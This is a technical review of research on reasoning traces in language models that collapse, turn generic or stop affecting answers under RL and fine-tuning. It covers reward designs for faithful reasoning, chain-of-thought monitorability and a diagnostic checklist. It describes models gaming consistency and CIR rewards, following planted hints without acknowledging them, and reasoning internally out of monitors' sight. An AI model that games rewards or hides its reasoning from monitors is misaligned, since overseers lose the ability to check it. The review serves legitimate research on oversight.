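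Sun and colleagues measured only a small effect. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on reasoning traces from a larger one, then trained it for 500 steps with rewards for IoU and format. On 10,000 test questions, the share of correct boxes rose from 61.4% to 62.7%. Among correct boxes, the share with the wrong object name rose from 6.5% to 7.9%. Of the 539 boxes that only the trained model got right, 15.8% had the wrong name, but these questions were probably harder than average. The name comes from a label in the final answer, so it is only indirect evidence about the trace.

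### One thought for every state

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GTR*, describe a much more severe failure. They used PPO to train LLaVA, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, on the 24-points card game. The model sees four cards and adds one number or operator at a time to a formula that should equal 24. A correct formula earns 10 points, and an illegal move or wrong formula loses 1 point. During training, the model's thoughts quickly lost their variety. Later checkpoints wrote that they should append 10 to the formula, and then did so, in quite different states of the game. A 13-billion-parameter model deteriorated in the same way, and doubling the training to 30,000 steps didn't help. The 7-billion-parameter model won 3.0% of games before reinforcement learning and 2.5% after.

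The agent's moves still matched its thoughts, but its thoughts no longer depended on the cards. Wei and colleagues attribute this to a reward that scores only the action. That can't be the whole cause, because the same kind of reward worked on three simpler card games, where thoughts rarely collapsed. Success rose from 59.5% to 90.5% in one of them and from 39% to 48% in another. The simpler games usually take at most five moves, while the 24-points game can take more than ten. An agent that almost never wins gets very little information about which thoughts help.

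Traces can also lose touch with the input while remaining varied. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, a follow-up to the study of game agents that stopped reasoning, split the variety of a model's traces into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

Here $X$ is the input and $Z$ is the trace. The conditional entropy $H(Z \mid X)$ measures how much traces vary for the same input, and the mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much a trace reveals about its input. A model that picks at random from the same twenty stock paragraphs for every puzzle has high conditional entropy and zero mutual information. Wang and colleagues call this template collapse, and developers who monitor only entropy would miss it.

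The mutual information is estimated from the probability the model assigns to each trace in a training batch after every prompt in that batch. If traces depend on their inputs, most will have their highest probability after their own prompt. With 64 prompts and fully generic traces, only 1.6% would. In training, this measure fell before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Some runs kept nearly perfect formatting even though their traces had little to do with the input. Across runs, the best version of the measure had a correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy, so mutual information is the better warning sign but not a precise one.

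They argue that this happens because the reward becomes too weak relative to other terms in the training objective. For a given prompt, the reward's contribution to the update is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\text{Var}(R \mid X)}$, the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. If all attempts at a puzzle score about the same, this contribution nearly vanishes. The penalty for diverging from the original model and the entropy bonus keep the same strength on every prompt, and neither depends on whether the reasoning trace fits the puzzle.

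Wang and colleagues tested this on Sokoban. They sorted the prompts by how much their rewards varied, split them into quarters, and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B on each quarter.

| Variation in reward | Success | Mutual information | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest quarter | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

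The last model's traces depended least on the puzzle, although they were more varied than those of the two models above it. With PPO, training only on prompts with high reward variation raised peak success on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%, and each step took less time because fewer responses entered the update. With GRPO, it raised success on Sokoban by 9 points but lowered it by 3 on FrozenLake, a navigation game in which reward variation differed little between prompts.

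Two of their results don't fit the explanation well. Changing the strength of the penalty and the entropy bonus rarely increased mutual information, although these terms are supposed to cause its loss. And when they trained a Sokoban agent on every prompt, but only on each prompt's best and worst attempts, success rose from 12.9% to 16.8% while mutual information fell from 0.83 to 0.20, so the agent can evidently improve while its traces become more generic. In the original *RAGEN* experiments, the Sokoban agent did about as well without reasoning, so traces that stopped fitting the puzzle would have done it little harm.

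### Measuring what the trace contributes

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested more directly whether the answer depends on the trace. Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), cuts the trace off after each token and checks how probable the model's final answer already is. If $p_k$ is the answer's probability after the first $k$ tokens of the trace and $p_T$ its probability after all $T$ tokens, then

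$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. It treats each probability as a yes-or-no distribution over whether the model gives that answer. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.1 during the first half of the trace and 0.9 during the second. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence between 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.53, so CIR is 0.27. If the probability is 0.9 from the start, CIR is zero, and the trace has merely followed a decision that the model had already made.

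The second metric, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), measures whether someone else could get the answer from the trace. Yu and colleagues deleted the answer from the trace and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. Cryptic notes that the model relies on have a high CIR and a low SR, while a clear explanation written after the model has settled on its answer has a low CIR and a high SR.

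Qwen2.5-3B was trained with GRPO on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. The prompt asked for reasoning between think tags, but the reward scored only the answer. Accuracy generally improved, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. By the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

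On tasks where both CIR and SR ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason scored on average 5 points lower than the same model trained on the same tasks to answer directly. On tasks where either measure ended high, it scored 18 points higher. The accuracy gap between reasoning and answering directly therefore seems to determine whether a trace stays useful, much as it determines whether a hybrid model keeps thinking. The direction of causation is less certain, because a model that never learned to reason well about a task would show the same pattern.

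The hardest level of the MATH benchmark gave the opposite result to the low-scoring tasks, with accuracy rising from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. By contrast, Llama-3.2-3B finished training on futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, with a trace that read "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions. Qi and colleagues' models did the same when choosing among candidate solutions.

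### Better answers from the same thinking

With open-ended questions, the reward usually comes from a model that scores the whole reply, and the reply can improve in many ways without better reasoning. In *RLVR Training of LLMs Does Not Improve Thinking Ability for General QA*, Li, Pang and Yu (2026) separated the trace from the answer by having the trained model write the trace and the original model write the answer, then doing the reverse. They measured gains on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by experts, in reward-model points and gains on MATH in percentage points of accuracy.

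| Model and questions | Only thinking trained | Only answering trained | Both trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ExpertQA | +0.0007 | +0.0306 | +0.0340 |
| Qwen3-4B, ExpertQA | −0.0003 | +0.0289 | +0.0300 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, ExpertQA | +0.0151 | +0.0209 | +0.0337 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | +7.60 | +7.45 | +9.20 |

For the two Qwen3 models on ExpertQA, almost all of the improvement came from better answering. (The untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.1842, so +0.0007 is negligible.) Li and colleagues describe thinking as the decisive factor on MATH, but in their results the two halves gained about equally. The worked solution after the closing tag may correct some of the same mistakes that a better trace would.

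The model did use these traces. When Li and colleagues gave the 1.7-billion-parameter model traces from an 8-billion-parameter one, its win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests, rose from 46% to 57%. Better thinking would have improved the answers, but training changed the answers directly because that was easier.

Their remedy, START, begins with a phase in which only the trace tokens contribute to the update, and then switches to ordinary training. The reward in the first phase still depends on the answer. START needs no additional model or labels. On ExpertQA, judges preferred its final answers to those of ordinary GRPO 59% of the time, although the average reward rose only from 0.2182 to 0.2201.

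Li and colleagues' own swaps show that the model's answering improved in the first phase, although they say it can't. After that phase, combining the new answering with old traces gained 0.0055, slightly more than the 0.0046 from combining new traces with the old answering. The same weights produce the trace and the answer, so updating one changes the other. START therefore shifts the balance towards better thinking, but it also changes the answering.

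### Correcting the thoughts directly

In Wei and colleagues' method, Guided Thought Reinforcement (GTR), a second model, GPT-4o, checks each of the agent's thoughts for misread cards and faulty reasoning and writes a corrected version. GPT-4o can call a program that finds valid formulas for the four cards. The agent learns to imitate the corrected thoughts through supervised training, while PPO continues to train its actions on the game's rewards. The supervised training samples from all the corrections collected so far, to keep the agent from forgetting earlier ones.

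| Method | Success on the 24-points game |
|---|---|
| PPO alone | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o with the program | 13.5% |
| Imitating corrected thoughts, no PPO | 11.0% |
| GTR | 17.5% |

The agent outperformed the model that corrected it, so it learned to do more than imitate that model. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, its success rate rose from 4% to 17%. Having a model score each thought numerically worked less well, raising the agent's returns somewhat but not its success rate. Wei and colleagues suggest this is partly because models are good at exploiting such scores.

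A written correction gives the agent no score to exploit, but the agent copies the corrector's mistakes. When GPT-4o had no access to the program, its corrections made too little sense to help. Training the agent to imitate GPT-4o's corrected actions as well as its thoughts also failed, because GPT-4o sometimes approved actions that didn't match the thoughts. The method takes a lot of computation, since GPT-4o has to review every move. When Wei and colleagues gradually reduced the weight on corrected thoughts, the agent drifted back towards collapse, so the reviews can't stop early. GTR trains both thoughts and actions but doesn't check whether the actions depend on the thoughts, so it relies on the agent to connect them.

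### Rewards that test the trace

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues added one of their measures, CIR or SR, to the reward for the answer. With either measure, the model's traces became more important to its answers and easier to follow, and final accuracy stayed about the same. Raising one measure generally raised the other. On tasks where the model initially got almost no answers right, the added reward improved the traces but didn't reliably improve accuracy.

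SR is expensive because every training response needs two answers from an outside model, so the SR run used four responses per question instead of eight and wasn't repeated with other random seeds. SR also has a loophole. If the trace repeats the question, GPT-4o-mini has the question both times and tends to give the same answer. The improvement remained in a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question from the trace. The reward also doesn't require the answer to be right. At the preferred weight, a wrong answer with a sufficient trace earns as much as a correct answer with an insufficient one.

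Using CIR as a reward requires no outside model, only the answer's probability after the full trace and at about ten cuts. But CIR depends on where in the trace the answer becomes likely. In the example with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, CIR rises from 0.27 to 0.48 if the decisive step moves from halfway through the trace to 90% of the way through. A model could therefore raise its CIR by putting filler before the decisive step or by leaving out the checks that normally follow it.

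Sun and colleagues reward a trace for making the correct answer more probable. Their method, Rita, keeps the trace that the model wrote, puts the reference answer after it and averages the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of that answer. This average is the thinking reward, $R_{\text{think}}$. A second term, the consistency reward, links it to the box that the model actually drew:

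$$R_{\text{cons}} = (\text{IoU} - 0.1)\,R_{\text{think}}.$$

They intended this term to penalise a response whose trace supports the right object but whose box misses it. But both terms have a weight of 1, so their sum is $(0.9 + \text{IoU})\,R_{\text{think}}$. A trace that supports the right object therefore still raises the total reward when the box misses completely, though less than when the box is right.

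With both terms, the 3-billion-parameter model named the right object for 86.6% of typical requests, up from 83.7% with the IoU reward alone, and for 75.0% of unusual ones, up from 71.5%. When Sun and colleagues scored the probability of the model's own answer instead of the reference answer, naming accuracy fell slightly, because that version also rewards confident mistakes.

Rita needs one more pass through the model for each response and a reference answer for each question. A model can exploit it most easily by stating the likely answer in the trace without working it out, which makes the answer tokens highly probable. Rita also can't help once the trace has stopped affecting the answer, because the reference answer then has the same probability after every trace and the thinking reward no longer favours one trace over another.

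Some rewards for consistency are much cruder. Fan, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs*, found that audio models often did worse when they reasoned, and worse still when they reasoned for longer. They trained a model, CESAR, with five rewards, including one for consistency between the trace, the question and the answer. They used a judge model to evaluate reasoning quality, but the consistency reward only measures word overlap. It compares the trace with the answer, and then with the question and its answer options. For each comparison, it divides the number of words the two texts share by the number of distinct words in the longer one.

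Word counts take almost no compute, but a model scores higher on them by copying the question than by reasoning. Suppose the question and options contain 30 distinct words and the answer is one of them. A trace that copies them all earns $30/30 + 1/30 = 1.03$. A real analysis with 60 distinct words, 15 of them from the question, earns $15/60 + 1/60 = 0.27$. A correct answer is worth 5, so on these two terms alone, copying earns more reward unless it lowers accuracy by more than 15 percentage points. Another reward counts phrases typical of structured reasoning and technical terms for sound, which a model can also insert without reasoning. Fan and colleagues report that reasoning improved accuracy after this training, and that CESAR outperformed GPT-4o Audio and Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMAU. The weakness of the consistency term may matter less in practice because accuracy is weighted five times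 as heavily.

### Shuffling the steps instead of cutting them

*CRoS* shows that a reward like CIR can make reasoning worse. Cutting a trace removes information, so a model can earn the reward by writing traces that are sensitive to cuts, whether or not they are good. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, propose changing the order of the steps and keeping all of them. Their method treats each line of the trace as a step and shuffles the lines twice. It then computes

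$$F = \ell(\text{original order}) - \text{average of } \ell(\text{shuffled orders}),$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. If the answer becomes much less likely after shuffling, the sequence of steps probably mattered. Among the correct responses to a question, the one with the highest $F$ gets a bonus of 0.3 and the one with the lowest loses 0.3, with the others spaced evenly in between. Wrong responses get neither, so a good score for the trace can't compensate for a wrong answer.

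They used GRPO to train Gemma-3-4B on logic puzzles about people's relationships and on Survo, a number-grid puzzle, then tested it on five other kinds of puzzle. In the comparison runs, Early Answering rewards the model if its answer changes when the trace is cut short, and Adding Mistakes rewards it if its answer changes when another model inserts errors into the trace. The table also reports how often the trace acknowledged a planted hint that had changed the answer, and a sycophancy score, which measures the model's tendency to follow such hints.

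| Reward added to accuracy | Accuracy | Mean tokens | Hints acknowledged | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 1,890 | 18.8% | 0.139 |
| Early Answering | 34.2% | 350 | 4.8% | 0.154 |
| CIR | 34.2% | 316 | 10.7% | 0.191 |
| Adding Mistakes | 43.0% | 754 | 16.1% | 0.159 |
| SR | 43.8% | – | 13.3% | 0.106 |
| CRoS | 46.8% | 1,762 | 34.0% | 0.218 |

The two rewards based on cutting the trace, CIR and Early Answering, shortened traces by more than 80%. A judge model rated 31% of the remaining steps as informative under CIR and 41% under Early Answering, compared with 52% of steps under the accuracy reward alone. Only 30% of CIR traces and 27% of Early Answering traces explicitly derived the answer, compared with 74% for CRoS. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models learned to leave out useful information, so that the answer became partly a guess and changed easily when the trace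 was cut. Models that double-check their work can recover from inserted errors, and after training with Adding Mistakes, the share of traces with self-correction fell from 18% to 12%.

CIR didn't always lower accuracy. When Yu and colleagues trained on Survo alone, CIR raised accuracy on the unseen puzzles from 39.2% with only the accuracy reward to 43.4%. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues also saw no loss of accuracy with Qwen models. In the *CRoS* experiments, adding SR to CIR restored the average length to 1,376 tokens, but accuracy reached only 38.2%.

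CRoS's lead in accuracy is less certain than the table suggests, because each figure comes from only 500 questions. On a test with 2,500 questions, it scored 44.9%, compared with 43.6% for the accuracy reward alone. The difference in acknowledged hints is larger, and it remained when a trace had to name the hint or its source to count (26.0% compared with 13.3%).

However, the model trained with CRoS also followed misleading hints more often. If the sycophancy score is the share of answers that switched to the hint, about 14% of its answers followed a hint without acknowledging it, compared with 11% under the accuracy reward alone. It was also less likely to decline unanswerable questions. Yu and colleagues suspect this happens because the model relies on its trace, so an answer or false premise in the reasoning carries over into the reply.

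CRoS adds a moderate amount of computation. A frozen copy of the original model scores each correct response three times, once in the original order and twice shuffled, without generating any text. Because the frozen copy does the scoring, $F$ measures how much the original model depends on the trace, and the model in training may come to use its traces differently. Order is also an imperfect sign of reasoning. A sound trace that rules out four suspects can do so in any order, so it would score low. A model could also raise its score without reasoning any better, by writing lines that make sense only after the previous one.

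### A few worked examples beforehand

A small amount of supervised training can reduce the need for these added rewards. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues chose eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended near zero, such as rotating a matrix and solving small sudokus. They asked OpenAI's o3-mini to explain solutions step by step as if to a student, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the explanations but not on the final answers. Then they applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer.

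| Example traces | CIR after training | SR after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. On one matrix problem, the fine-tuned model wrote out the matrix after each operation, whereas before fine-tuning it had only restated the task.

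The two or eight examples probably got the model to sample a style of reasoning that it had rarely tried, and reinforcement learning then strengthened that style because it led to more correct answers. So few examples could hardly have taught the model eight kinds of puzzle, but they widened the accuracy gap. Adding them takes little work, though someone has to find a stronger model that can explain the task, and the trained model may also pick up that model's habits.

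Training a model on supervised reasoning traces doesn't ensure that it will keep using that reasoning if the reward doesn't require it. Sun and colleagues' object-finding model had trained on a full set of distilled traces, filtered for correct answers, before its labels began to diverge from its boxes. It could draw the right box while naming the wrong object and still receive the full IoU reward, which measures only box overlap.

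## Other causes of missing reasoning, and how to tell them apart

Causes other than reinforcement learning can make a model stop writing reasoning traces. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples without traces can do so within a few hundred steps. A model may also become so good at answering directly that thinking adds little, or its developers may have rewarded brevity. Most evaluations can't distinguish these causes because they report only the share of correct answers.

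### What an accuracy score hides

*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) sorts responses into four groups by their reasoning traces. A valid trace is complete, contains some text and is in a form that a program can separate from the answer. An empty trace has tags with nothing between them. A trace is missing if there is nothing to extract, and truncated if it starts but never properly ends. The paper also reports accuracy on only the responses with valid traces.

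If $v$ is the share of valid traces, $a_v$ the accuracy of those responses and $a_o$ the accuracy of all the others, then

$$\text{accuracy} = v\,a_v + (1-v)\,a_o.$$

When $a_o$ is close to $a_v$, the valid share $v$ can fall to zero with little change in the overall score. If $v$ falls while $a_v$ stays high, the model still reasons well but does so less often. Twist and colleagues treat this pattern as the signature of a collapse. If $v$ and $a_v$ both fall, the reasoning has probably got worse too.

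Comparing $a_v$ with $a_o$ doesn't give the accuracy gap, because a model may think about different questions from those it answers directly. Suppose a hybrid model answers 100 easy questions directly and gets 95 right, then thinks about 100 hard ones and gets 60 right. Thinking seems to lower accuracy by 35 points. Forcing both modes on all 200 questions might show that thinking gets 96 of the easy ones right and direct answers get only 20 of the hard ones right. Thinking would then raise accuracy by one point on easy questions and 40 on hard ones. The share of responses in each mode also needs to be split by difficulty, since a model that thinks half the time may be choosing the harder questions or choosing at random.

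### Four models that lost their traces without reinforcement learning

Twist and colleagues fine-tuned four open reasoning models on 2,674 chemistry questions. Each training response contained an explanation and an answer but no reasoning trace. Qwen3-8B's chat template puts an empty think block before these responses, while the defaults for the other three models leave out the tags. Training lasted about 2,000 steps of four examples each.

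The table shows the models' percentage scores on 256 questions each from chemistry, GSM8K (school maths) and EvalPlus (Python programming), before and after training. Most of the scores after training have a margin of error of 4 to 7 points.

| Model | Test | Accuracy | Valid traces | Accuracy with a valid trace | Main failure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chemistry | 28.9 → 54.1 | 73.0 → 0.0 | 39.6 → – | 100.0 empty |
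| | GSM8K | 95.3 → 79.5 | 98.4 → 60.2 | 96.8 → 98.4 | 21.7 empty, 18.2 truncated |
| | EvalPlus | 65.6 → 67.4 | 93.8 → 92.0 | 70.0 → 73.2 | 7.6 truncated |
| Olmo-3-7B | Chemistry | 23.8 → 19.9 | 83.6 → 59.2 | 28.5 → 33.6 | 40.8 truncated |
| | GSM8K | 96.5 → 41.4 | 99.6 → 44.9 | 96.9 → 92.2 | 55.1 truncated |
| | EvalPlus | 74.2 → 71.7 | 99.2 → 97.3 | 74.8 → 73.7 | 2.7 truncated |
| Llama-R1-8B | Chemistry | 32.4 → 54.5 | 57.4 → 0.2 | 51.7 → – | 99.8 missing |
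| | GSM8K | 85.9 → 69.9 | 93.8 → 58.6 | 89.2 → 76.0 | 41.4 missing |
| | EvalPlus | 66.8 → 58.4 | 91.4 → 68.6 | 73.1 → 67.5 | 31.4 missing |
| Nemotron-7B | Chemistry | 34.0 → 53.5 | 73.0 → 0.0 | 46.5 → – | 100.0 missing |
| | GSM8K | 94.5 → 92.4 | 100.0 → 99.4 | 94.5 → 92.5 | 0.4 missing |
| | EvalPlus | 67.6 → 66.4 | 89.8 → 88.5 | 75.2 → 75.0 | 11.5 truncated |

On chemistry, three of the models almost entirely stopped writing valid traces while their accuracy rose by 20 to 25 points. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed this. For Qwen3-8B, the share of valid traces fell to about 10% by step 400, after about 1,600 examples. The training responses explained the answer before stating it, so the models probably still wrote some working, but no longer in the think block.

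On GSM8K, the effect on accuracy depends on the type of failure. Olmo's accuracy equals its valid share times its accuracy with a valid trace ($0.449 \times 0.922 = 0.414$), so its truncated responses all counted as wrong. If the same holds for Qwen3-8B, valid traces account for 59.2 of its 79.5 points, and the other 20.3 come from the 21.7% of responses with empty traces. About 94% of those responses would then be correct, and Qwen3-8B's loss of accuracy would come almost entirely from traces it started but didn't finish.

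Llama-R1-8B's accuracy also fell when it produced a valid trace, from 89% to 76%. When Twist and colleagues trained it with empty think blocks instead of no tags, it produced a valid trace on every GSM8K question but still scored only 70%. Losing traces can't explain that drop, so the fine-tuning must have made its reasoning worse.

Most of Olmo's truncated GSM8K responses ended long before the token limit. Its template opens the think block in advance, so a response that went straight to the answer and stopped would also count as truncated. Some of these responses could be direct answers written inside the think block, though Twist and colleagues don't establish the cause.

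The default format was often worse at preserving reasoning traces. Without tags, Qwen3-8B kept valid traces on 96% of GSM8K questions instead of 60%. Olmo did better with empty blocks (80% instead of 45%), and the format made little difference for Nemotron. In smaller checks with one random seed, Qwen3-14B also lost its traces on chemistry, and Qwen3-8B lost them after training on maths or code. Lower learning rates delayed the loss of traces but also made the models learn chemistry more slowly.

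### Why fine-tuning works so fast

Supervised fine-tuning makes the exact text of each training response more likely, and an empty think block is part of that text. In the earlier model, where $\theta$ sets the probability $p$ of thinking, training on a direct response maximises $\log(1-p)$. The slope is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\log(1-p) = -p.$$

Accuracy doesn't appear in this expression. The push from fine-tuning is also strongest when the model nearly always thinks, which is where the push from reinforcement learning is weakest. At $p = 0.99$ the slope is −0.99, while an accuracy-only reward with a gap of −0.02 gives $0.99 \times 0.01 \times (-0.02) = -0.0002$. The two methods use different learning rates, so these slopes aren't directly comparable, but fine-tuning can teach a model to answer directly even if it has never sampled a direct answer.

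This makes the cause harder to identify in runs that combine both kinds of training, such as StepFun's audio run, which followed fine-tuning on many empty think blocks.

Twist and colleagues tried three remedies. The first leaves the empty block in the training text but excludes it from the loss, so the model learns the answer without learning to produce the empty block. The second excludes the prompt as well. The third fills the block with reasoning written by GPT-5-mini, a model from OpenAI. For Qwen3-8B on chemistry, the results were:

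| Training | Accuracy | Valid traces | Accuracy with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty block, ordinary loss | 54.1% | 0.0% | – |
| Empty block excluded from the loss | 42.8% | 81.4% | 52.5% |
| Block and prompt excluded | 45.1% | 83.0% | 54.1% |
| Traces from GPT-5-mini | 50.8% | 99.2% | 51.2% |

Excluding the block kept most of the traces but lowered accuracy by 11 points. Nearly all of that loss came from the 18% of responses with unfinished traces, since responses with finished traces were about as accurate as direct answers. Reinforcement learning on these questions would therefore probably push the model towards direct answers, at least until it learned to finish its traces. GPT-5-mini's traces worked well for three of the models but badly for Olmo, which then produced a valid trace on only 22% of GSM8K questions.

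### Models that need to write less

A model can also need a trace less because it can do more of the reasoning inside the network. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Models with lower perplexity, meaning they were less uncertain about the next token, were better at solving problems without written reasoning. Some architecture changes helped too. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and this ability.

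The looped transformer may be one such architectural change. It reuses the same layers several times, so it does more computation per token. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), media reports suggested that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has this design, but OpenAI hasn't fully confirmed it.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on its tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models AISI tested reached at most about six minutes. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, not how long the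 model took.

An accuracy-only reward probably gives a weaker incentive to think as direct answers improve. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time when it thinks, and better pretraining raises its direct accuracy from 50% to 90%. The accuracy gap shrinks from 45 points to 5, and at $p = 0.9$ the gradient towards thinking falls from 0.041 to 0.0045. A gradient that small may not outweigh the effect of length normalisation when wrong responses are long.

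This is an inference, and it may not hold if developers replace the problems a model can now solve directly with ones it can't, because the gap would then reopen. AISI also tested what models can do without writing out their reasoning, and a model with that ability may still write traces, whether or not it uses them.

### What readers of the trace lose

People who check models value the reasoning trace, even though it doesn't count toward the reward. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere argue that written reasoning lets overseers look for an intention to misbehave. They say this opportunity may be fragile and want developers to consider how their decisions affect it. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors that read the trace do better than those that see only a model's actions, and that longer traces are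 typically easier to monitor.

Shorter traces therefore give reviewers less to inspect, even on questions where accuracy doesn't fall. When a model answers directly, reviewers can inspect only the result. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers regularly publish a few indicators of how readable and informative their models' traces are, so that outsiders can track how they change.

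The third cause, deliberately rewarding brevity, has the same drawback. It is easy to identify when the reward includes an explicit length penalty or a bonus for direct answers, but a strict token limit or a learned reward that gives long text lower scores can have a similar effect. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a model that became harder to monitor after its traces were compressed. They made it easier to monitor again by rewarding traces that carry information about the model's output. This reward needs no labels and no monitor, so the model can't learn to fool a particular monitor during training.

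### Finding the cause in a given run

A developer with access to the checkpoints can narrow down the cause in six steps.

1. Measure the shares of valid, empty, missing and truncated traces at each checkpoint, separately for easy and hard questions. Read some of the text after the closing tag, because the model may have moved its reasoning there. If many traces are truncated, find out whether they hit the token limit or stopped early.

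2. Find the training stage in which valid traces declined. If it was supervised fine-tuning, look for training examples with empty or missing traces, then repeat the stage with the empty blocks excluded from the loss.

3. If the decline came during reinforcement learning, list every part of the reward that depends on length or mode, and rerun without those parts. If the traces survive, the brevity reward was at least a necessary part of the cause. Test a tight token limit the same way, by raising it.

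4. If only accuracy is left in the reward, force both modes on the same training questions, once at the start of the run and once just before the decline. Small gaps matter, so this takes many questions. If the modes disagree on a fifth of them, the measured gap has a standard error of 2.8 points with 256 questions and 1 point with 2,000.

5. If thinking earns no more reward than answering directly, check when that became true. Direct answers that were already as good at the start point to easy questions or to abilities from earlier training. If they caught up during the run, repeat the comparison on new questions of the same kind. A gap that reappears there suggests that the model memorised its training questions.

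6. If thinking is clearly more accurate and still declines, suspect the algorithm. Rerun with the same weight on every token and with several random seeds. If thinking then survives in every run, length normalisation is the likely cause, and if the outcome changes from seed to seed, chance probably decided it.
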